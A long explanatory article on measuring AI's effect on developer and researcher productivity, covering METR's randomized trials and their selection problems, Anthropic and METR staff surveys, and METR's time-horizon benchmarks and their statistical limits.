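The 30% to 50% in METR's survey is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks held back. METR thinks this selection affected a minority of both developers and tasks, which would limit how far off the estimate can be.

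The rise in refusals is not a reliable measure of how much the tools had improved, because METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with slow work. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the extra selection, but that the pay cut probably contributed.

Selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, work without AI would look faster than it really was, and the benefit of AI would look smaller.

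Working with several agents at once also made time hard to measure. A developer might spend 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something else during the 45 minutes it runs. If the same task takes an hour by hand, the speed uplift is 4x by the developer's working time and 1x by the clock. Developers who used agents this way told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

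One problem could have inflated the measured speedup. Some developers said that the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions. If they tested less when using AI, part of the time saved would come from doing less work. On balance, METR still considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the speedup. It believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

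### Which tasks and developers gained most

An outside blogger used METR's published data to check how much the effect varied. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

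TFD also tried a rough correction for the missing data, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were absent. It assigned withheld tasks the extra gain of about 7 percentage points seen on the promising tasks, and absent developers the gain of the best participant. With rounded figures, the developers in the sample save 6% on the tasks they submitted and 13% on the ones they held back, averaging 9.5%. The absent developers save 25% and 32%, averaging 28.5%. The average of the two groups is 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports.

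A 20% time saving is a speed uplift of 1.25. TFD presents this figure as an exploration of what selection might do, not as a best guess, and uses assumptions that favour large gains. One is the one-hour cutoff, which was picked after some experimenting because it produced a bigger difference between tasks. TFD gives no confidence intervals, and the highest estimate among dozens of developers is partly due to luck.

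The correction could still be too small. It assumes that the missing tasks resemble the most promising ones in the sample, but the developer who described 20-hour jobs shrinking to two hours was leaving out tasks with far larger savings. If many developers did the same, researchers can't tell from the sample how much they gained.

### Other ways to run the experiment

METR listed six approaches that it might use instead:

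- **Short, intensive experiments.** Developers may accept a few days without AI more readily than months, especially for higher pay. But a few days may not cover long projects or give people time to change how they work.
- **Fixed tasks.** If researchers choose the tasks, participants can't hold any back. The 2023 Copilot trial worked this way, and its web server shows the danger of choosing a task that is unusually easy for AI.
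- **Assigning whole developers.** Each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This removes some of the selection of tasks, but fewer people will accept a chance of giving up AI altogether. Developers also differ from one another far more than one developer's tasks do, so a trial of the same size is less precise.
- **Observational data.** Researchers can study commits and records of AI sessions without forbidding anything. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, for example, compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, but the companies chose when to adopt.
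- **Questionnaires.** METR has since surveyed technical workers about the value of their work with AI, despite the errors in self-reports that its own trial exposed.
- **Tests of AI working alone.** These include METR's time-horizon tests, which need no human volunteers to give up AI but measure what a model can do and not how much time a person saves.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems, based on interviews with 16 specialists who had run such studies in fields from biology to education. Models can change during a study, so early and late participants use different tools. AI is also in so much everyday software that it is hard to keep a comparison group from using it. The specialists' suggestions included freezing the model version for the length of a study and agreeing on what people in the comparison group may use.

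### Trials of coding agents in 2026

In early December 2026, METR's home page listed no newer productivity trial of developers. Several other teams have tested coding tools in 2026, but none has repeated METR's experiment with experienced developers working on their own projects.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 54 computer science students who built a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. Each student was randomly assigned either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so both groups had AI. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

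The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. When both groups extended their games with only the chatbot to help, the agent users' lead mostly disappeared. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse on the extension.

In a January trial by Anthropic, developers learning an unfamiliar programming library finished slightly sooner with AI, though the difference could have been chance, and scored 17% lower on a quiz about what they had just used. Both trials suggest that a speedup on one task can come partly at the expense of later work. That matters less if the developer will always have an agent to make the next change, unless they need to notice when the agent is wrong.

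Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (7 December 2026) reports a larger trial that comes closer to research. The trial recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave a random 400 of them two months of Claude Code. Over six months they started 14% more data-based projects than the comparison group, but they did not submit or post more papers.

The same study followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to adopt agents, and they produced more research than those who had not. They may have been more productive to begin with, but without the randomized group, readers could easily have credited their extra output to AI.

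The missing papers are weaker evidence against AI than they seem. Six months is a short time to take a new project to submission, and the trial compared people offered Claude Code with people not offered it, whether or not they used AI. In the group with free access, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the other group. Suppose these were the shares using AI for anything, and that AI doubled the output of everyone who used it. Average output would then be 1.34 times that of someone without AI in one group and 1.25 times in the other, a difference of only 7%.

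### From open-source maintenance to AI research

Even if no developer had refused to take part or held back a task, METR's trials would measure AI's effect on maintaining open-source software, not on research at a leading AI company. The first trial left out code review and design discussions, and included no experiments that needed days of computing time. AI might save less time overall in a job with more of these activities.

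Other differences could make the trial understate the gain in AI research. Researchers' one-off scripts may need little polish, while the trial's projects had strict rules about style and documentation. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects. Staff at AI companies also tend to know the tools well and may have access to unreleased models.

Denicola thought the best hope for saving time was to give many agents separate tasks and review each one's work in turn. The first trial provided little evidence about this way of working because participants worked mostly on one task at a time. In the second trial, parallel work was one reason the time measurements were unreliable.

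The tools have also changed since the first trial. Developers did most of its tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4, and METR published the results that July. Thomas had twice cited the 19% slowdown in earlier articles, but by August 2026 thought that presenting the figure as proof about current tools was as misleading as relying on vendors' press releases.

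## What staff say AI does for their output

METR's trials timed volunteers working on open-source projects. Much of the public evidence on staff productivity at leading AI companies comes instead from asking employees how much AI helps them.

Staff have difficulty estimating how much AI changes their output. Someone who used AI every day last month has to guess what they would have worked on without it, how long that work would have taken and what they would have given up on.

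### Two readings of "how much faster"

METR points out that people can answer a question about speed in at least two ways, depending on which tasks they have in mind. They can consider the tasks they do now and estimate how long those would take without AI, or consider the tasks they would have done without AI and estimate how much sooner AI lets them finish.

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week on experiments and papers, and AI doesn't speed up any of that work. AI does make websites easy to build, so the researcher now spends 36 hours a week on research and four on a project website that would take 120 hours by hand. Doing this week's tasks without AI would take 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher could truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But the original 40 hours of research would still take 40 hours with AI, so the researcher could just as truthfully report no gain.

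Neither answer gives the value uplift. The researcher chose to give up four hours of research for the website, so the website is presumably worth at least that much to them. If it is worth eight hours of research, the week is now worth 44 hours instead of 40, a value uplift of 1.1.

METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys may be thinking of the tasks they do now. They would then overstate their gains, because AI leads people to take on work that it does very quickly but that matters less.

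### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, 132 staff reported that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude. How they interpreted the question about output could therefore have made a large difference to their answers, since that work counts only if they were thinking of their current tasks rather than their old ones.

Anthropic then ran smaller surveys for its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. For Opus 4.5, heavy users of Claude reported a median of 2 times their output without AI, and a mean above 3. For Opus 4.6, 16 people reported gains equivalent to 1.3 to 8 times their output without AI, with a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.5. In both surveys, a few very high answers pulled the mean above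 the median.

The March 2026 poll about Mythos Preview was much larger, with 130 respondents, but also more casual. According to the *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), Anthropic asked staff on Slack how much more they had produced over the past week than they would have without access to any model. It told them that a quick estimate was fine and that anyone who had not made meaningful use of Mythos Preview should skip the question. The possible answers were 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10 and "20 or more". Participation was voluntary, so those with the most to say about the model may have been more likely to answer.

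The system card reports a geometric mean of about 4. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, and very high answers raise it less than they raise an ordinary mean. For the answers 2, 2 and 16, the geometric mean is the cube root of 64, which is 4, while the ordinary mean is 6.7 and the median is 2.

In the later article *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic instead says the median respondent gave a figure of around 4. But 4 was not one of the options. With 130 answers, the median is halfway between the 65th and 66th, so it could be 4 only if exactly half the respondents chose 3 or less and the other half chose 5 or more. Anthropic may have used "median" loosely to mean the geometric mean.

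Staff were asked to use the more cautious of the two readings. In the question's example, an answer of 1.25 meant 25% more output on core team projects that staff would have done with or without AI. Websites and dashboards that staff built only because AI made it easy should not count. METR showed that a gain on the old mix of tasks is a lower bound on the value uplift if people spend their time sensibly, so an accurate answer of 4 could understate the value of Mythos Preview to staff. But people making a quick estimate in a chat channel may not have noticed the restriction, and may have misjudged the answer even if they did.

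Anthropic has similar doubts. It expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4, partly because many respondents may not have thought through the subtleties of the question. The Opus 4.7 system card calls the poll somewhat useful for tracking change over time but treats the number as highly uncertain. One reason it gives is that many staff were already doing different kinds of work than when the models were weaker. They may have no recent memory of doing their current work without AI.

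According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times in the first weeks of internal use that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would not have found cases where staff had overlooked the model's contribution.

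A separate survey, meant to take ten minutes, asked 18 people how Mythos Preview compared with an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought the model could already replace such a person, and four more gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. About 13 thought it could already manage a day-long task alone. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the questions with the respondents, as had happened at the previous release, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

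These answers are consistent with the figure of 4, because a tool can multiply a skilled person's output without being able to do the job alone. Anthropic didn't run a new staff survey for Opus 4.7 because it considered that model less capable than Mythos Preview.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people to try to separate value from speed. Of these, 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were professional software developers, 71 were researchers and 48 founded or managed organizations. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years and using AI coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

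METR asked one question about speed and three about value, in which value meant whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The three value questions were roughly as follows:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
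- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The months question roughly measures serial labour acceleration for one person, and the copies question roughly measures parallel labour acceleration. Someone who would have needed two months should answer 2 to the first question and one half to the third. Their answer to the copies question should usually be higher than 2, because adding people helps less than making one person faster.

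The median speed gain was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, but was surprised that the gap wasn't wider.

The answers about value were less consistent than METR had hoped. The months and fraction questions should have given about the same result, but their results differed meaningfully. The answers about copies were not clearly higher than those about months. Respondents may not have distinguished between the questions as finely as METR did, so the choice of question can move the estimate from 1.4 to 2 without any change in the work.

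METR also scored each response for signs of carelessness, such as shares of working time that added up to 150% or more, or contradictory answers about whether AI slowed the respondent down or sped them up. It removed the 10 worst of 359 responses. Only about a third of responses showed no signs of carelessness, but most of the signs were minor. Most of METR's main findings did not depend on how strict the filter was, though the median speed gain varied the most with the filter's strictness.

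### Estimates for 2025 and 2027

METR also asked respondents to answer one of the value questions for a year earlier and a year later. The median respondent estimated a value uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, an increase of about 54%, and expected 2.5 for March 2027, a further increase of 25%.

The figure of 1.3 for March 2025 is close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, but the trial estimated that AI was slowing them down. The survey respondents were a different group, so they could have been right about their own work. Still, the agreement suggests that people can report similar beliefs about AI that are consistently wrong.

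### The lowest and highest answers

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. METR leans weakly towards thinking that they lowered their answers towards the truth because they knew the trial had found a gap between what people believed and what was measured. They may instead have given that finding too much weight and lowered their answers too far. The difference could also be real, if AI is less suited to METR's work or if staff have fewer chances to switch to tasks where it helps most.

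METR looked closely at the seven people who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions of what agents had done did not match its own sense of what agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this showed a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

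None of the seven was clear evidence of a tenfold gain in value. But METR describes this check as ad hoc and possibly biased itself, and outsiders often can't see an employee's most valuable work. Seven extreme cases are also weak evidence about the people who answered 1.5 or 2. METR considers the survey's averages plausible but thinks respondents might have given lower answers if they had thought for longer.

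METR tried to check the answers by asking respondents how much salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of that month's salary. This fits with a sizeable gain, but METR treats it as weak evidence. The amounts varied enormously, and some people offered more than their whole salary, which METR had Claude estimate from their employer and location. Employees also don't receive most of the value they create at work, so a tool could be worth far more to the employer than to the person using it.

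### Who answered

METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, its own staff and their contacts, and the social network X. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their networks. METR paid around 70% of participants an average of $200.

With so few replies, the people who finished the survey could differ a great deal from those who ignored it, perhaps because they had thought more about AI or held unusual views about it. Enthusiasts might be keen to describe their gains, but sceptics might be just as keen to correct the hype, so the direction of the error is unclear. Respondents who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains. If they were also more likely to reply, the medians would be too high for technical workers in general, but perhaps closer to what heavy users at AI companies would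 say.

### A staff survey as safety evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed that part of the report, with access to some non-public material, and found the case inadequate. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and there were problems with how Anthropic framed the questions. It also cited its own findings on how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these.

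METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one respondent's missing answer as a negative one in its summary. The sample had fewer than 20 people, so one respondent made up more than 5% of it. The error shifted the result towards the conclusion Anthropic was defending, that the model is less capable.

METR's review also faulted the wider argument for overlooking that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it. A survey about whether a model can replace a researcher could miss such a speedup, because staff might truthfully answer no while getting much more done with the model's help.

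METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. This included METR's own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. For future surveys, METR recommended larger samples, more finely graded answers and different framing. The Mythos Preview poll the following month had a far larger sample and eight possible answers, but it still relied on quick estimates from volunteers.

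### Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55

When Greenblatt responded to the Mythos Preview figure, Anthropic had published only a few sentences about the poll. It wrote in the system card that it took the result seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of the model. Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's post that readers could not tell whether Anthropic actually believed there was a fourfold gain, or what had increased. Anthropic hadn't published the poll question or said how long people had spent answering it. This mattered more than usual because the public could not use Mythos Preview, so the poll was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up Anthropic's work.

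Greenblatt's own best guess was a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. An acceleration of 1.55 would make AI as useful to staff as being able to fit 62 hours of unaided work into a 40-hour week, while an acceleration of 4 would correspond to 160 hours. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

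Both estimates could be right if staff answered the poll with only their coding in mind. The hypothetical research team described earlier had a speed uplift of 4 on coding but a serial labour acceleration of only 1.6, because coding was half of its work. People who have just received a better model may be especially likely to answer about coding alone, because they notice the tasks that used to fill their week and are now quick. But if staff answered the question as Anthropic worded it, about their output on core projects, the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

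Dario Amodei gave a still lower estimate in February 2026, around the time that the Opus 4.6 survey found a median of 2. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He seems to have meant the pace of the company's work as a whole, which can rise much less than individual output.

Greenblatt describes 1.55 as a low-confidence, low-precision guess. It is an outsider's judgement informed partly by conversations with Anthropic employees, so it also depends on self-reports, though from people who may have thought harder about the question. It could also be too low, since METR (2026) later estimated from Anthropic's code output that uplift for the company's researchers was above 2. METR warned, however, that wordier or less useful AI code could have inflated its estimate.

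After Greenblatt's post, Anthropic published the poll's wording and its own doubts in the Opus 4.7 system card, which he welcomed.

### Where surveys reach further than trials

Surveys are faster than randomized trials, and a company may want to know what a model does for its staff before deciding whether to release it. Anthropic could ask 130 people about an early version of Mythos Preview in the week they were using it. A randomized trial would have required some of them to work without their best tool, and they could have refused, as many developers did when METR asked.

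Surveys can also cover work that is hard to time, such as choosing a research direction or deciding that an experiment has failed. METR's respondents could include in their answers the benefit of abandoning a bad idea a week early, which would not show up in a count of code or finished tasks.

Surveys have tended to find bigger gains than experiments, but the gap doesn't show how much people overestimate those gains. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better, so part of the gap could be real improvement. Reducing every self-report by the error found in early 2025 would assume that people misjudge today's agents as they misjudged Cursor. If they don't, the correction would hide a real speedup.

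Changes in reported uplift over time may be more reliable than the levels. If someone always reports twice their true uplift, a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 will appear as a rise from 2.4 to 3, but the ratio of 1.25 will be correct. Anthropic asked the same staff for estimates for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to allow this kind of comparison. Comparing the published results of separate surveys is much less reliable. The mean of about 2.5 for Opus 4.6 came from 16 people, and the geometric mean of about 4 for Mythos Preview came from 130 volunteers, so some of the difference could come from who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

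A survey of individuals can also miss some of AI's effect. METR points out that its questions leave out research that AI does by itself and changes in how a company organizes its work. If agents run experiments overnight that no employee thinks of as their own output, the survey would understate AI's contribution even if every respondent answered accurately.

### Better questions and better respondents

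METR recommends that AI companies define what they are asking staff about, preferably the value of their work. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. These people already decide how much to spend on AI tools, and might judge the benefits more impartially than people who enjoy using the tools.

Managers, like their staff, can't observe how much would have been done in the same month without AI, and at an AI company they have a product to sell. Their view also depends on what they measure. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that when the accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives, 12% said AI had both raised their revenue and cut their costs, while 56% said they were getting nothing out of it. An executive who looks at revenue could miss gains in output that haven't yet reached customers. But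 staff can miss extra work that falls on other people or comes later. Platformer also cites a study by the software company Workday, which found that later work offset much of the time employees said AI had saved them.

Greenblatt is more interested in surveying employees who know exactly what "uplift" can mean and care about forecasting than in surveying an unbiased sample of staff. This would reduce confusion about the question, but people who follow AI forecasting closely may share assumptions about the answer. He would also like an outside organization to run the surveys using the same method at every company, and companies to publish the views of named leaders with their reasons.

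METR hopes to survey the same people again. In March 2027 it could compare their forecast of 2.5 with what they report then, and see whether those who expected the largest gains also say they got them. Asking the same people would remove differences in who responds, apart from those who drop out, but it would not show whether their beliefs were true.

To test that, METR suggests attaching real consequences to its salary question. Respondents would say how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and some would then lose access. People would have a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost access would spend a month working without AI, which respondents only imagine when they answer the other questions.

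## What time-horizon tests measure

Trials and surveys depend on people, who may refuse to work without AI or misjudge how much it helps them. In METR's time-horizon tests, an AI model works on tasks alone. Its time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

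### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from four file names, took people a few seconds. One 56-minute task was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

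METR first times hired professionals on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable time, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged 2026 set.

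METR then runs each model several times on every task, records each attempt as a success or a failure, and fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t. Fitting the formula finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. The formula uses logarithms, so going from one hour to four is the same size step as going from four to 16.

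The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and a model may do much better or worse on any one of them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model reliably completes can get more out of it than its horizon suggests.

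### The record

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. That change raises the horizon's growth from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold.

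| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top is about 11 times the bottom. Earlier intervals had reached about a factor of two in each direction, which makes the top about four times the bottom.

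METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the results don't show how long a task must be before the model often fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but few of its tasks were beyond the latest models. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that in February, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

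With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the result a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a few of them simply suited the model.

The estimate can fall when a model does better. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. Its few failures on these easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

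### The trend is firmer than the levels

METR's standard analysis treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from one or two people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis in late November without that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

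An error that changes every task's estimated length by the same factor doesn't affect the trend, but an error in only the long tasks does. Suppose the best horizon appears to rise from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If METR has overestimated the length of only the long tasks, the true rise might be from one hour to four, which is two doublings, or one every six months.

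METR can't rule out an error that affects only the long tasks, because most of them had no human completion times when it reviewed the method in January. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but could not test it without more data.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that outside this range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in about 2024, so the growth in that period probably looks more impressive than it was. This problem doesn't affect the growth from one hour to 27 hours.

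The 50% success standard may make progress look slower than it is. People also fail more often at long tasks, so a model could match them without reaching 50%. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than about a minute, though METR says many of the failures were for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead compares models with people at each task length, and argues that METR's fixed success rates probably understate how fast models are approaching human level.

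### Why a one-hour horizon did not make developers faster

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, yet METR's early-2025 trial found that experienced developers were slower when they could use it. Most of the tasks in the trial took two hours or less. Both results can be right, partly because an hour of work meant something different in each study.

METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have never seen the code. The developers in the trial had worked on their projects for years. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity with the code matters on a small set of changes to METR's own software, and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers.

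If that ratio held in the trial, a job that took a maintainer one hour would have taken a newcomer 5 to 18 hours. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1, METR's formula gives a 17% chance of success on a 5-hour task and a 5% chance on an 18-hour task. A model that could do half of the tasks that take a newcomer one hour might therefore have failed at most of the work in the trial.

The studies also differed in what counted as success. A time-horizon task is complete when the result passes an automatic check, but the developers in the trial had to satisfy human reviewers. METR has examined this difference using SWE-bench, a standard test in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source projects and passes if its fix satisfies the project's own tests. Maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026)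 attributes the rejections to poor code quality and broken conventions. In other work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole rather than by automatic scores.

A rejected fix can still be useful. If a maintainer can correct the style in five minutes, the AI may have saved an hour. Treating every rejection as a complete failure would therefore understate the benefit, although it is overstated when every passed test counts as finished work.

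*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original paper, argues that what matters most in any month-long task is whether the AI has a reliable way to check its answer. The review predicts that models will succeed half the time within five years on tasks with such a check, but much real software work has none.

### From a success rate to time saved

Even a perfectly accurate success rate leaves out the time that people spend on the AI's work. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. A person writes instructions for an AI, checks the result and, if it is wrong, does the whole task by hand. If c is the time spent on prompting and checking, and p is the AI's chance of success, the expected time in minutes is:

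c + (1 − p) × 60

| AI's chance of success | Prompting and checking | Expected time redoing the task | Total | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| 50% | 35 minutes | 30 minutes | 65 minutes | 0.92 |
| 25% | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.00 |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.22 |

With a 50% chance of success, the AI saves time only if prompting and checking take less than 30 minutes. The first two rows describe the same model with the same horizon, but in the second the person would have been faster without the AI. If half of the answers that pass the tests are unusable, as in the third row, the AI saves no time.

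The example assumes that the person always notices a wrong answer and can't reuse any of it. Unnoticed mistakes would make AI look better than it is, and reusable parts would make AI more helpful than the table suggests. The person might also do other work while the AI runs.

METR warned in January that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent on a longer task may need help half as often, but each failure may take more work to fix. To convert horizons into speedups, METR would need to record how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

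### Benchmarks and everyday work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use agents. By Naam's projection, the best models in September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That length is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

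The projection probably exaggerates the gap. Naam derived it from scores on a capability index, and METR's own November figure of 27 hours was for a 50% success rate. In the original study, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that still holds, the best public models had an 80% horizon of around five and a half hours, about 27 times OpenAI's figure rather than 133 times. That gap is still large, but messy tasks and missing context could account for much of it.

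Anthropic has published a more favourable measure of everyday work. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and staff may have given Claude only problems they thought it could handle. Anthropic doesn't say how long these problems would have taken a person, so the figure can't be converted into a time horizon.

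Kwa and colleagues tested whether models improve more slowly on realistic tasks. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or its setting kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the set. That supports using the trend in time horizons even where the horizons themselves are too high, although METR's messiest tasks were still tidier than most jobs.

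METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates outside software, but their lengths varied widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Some critics doubt that the similar growth proves much. One, who wrote *Against the METR graph* for Transformer, later argued that the benchmarks for other domains share the same weaknesses as those for software, including guessed task times, unrealistic tasks and AI companies training their models for such tests.

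### Tests of judgment

AI research also involves deciding what to work on, which no automatic check can score. METR's November update added tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers, who design such tests for a living, scored the results. They considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

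On METR's coding and optimization tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR had noticed a similar contrast in June, when Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model had solved before, but chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

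Anthropic's internal tests cover both kinds of work. In one, Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

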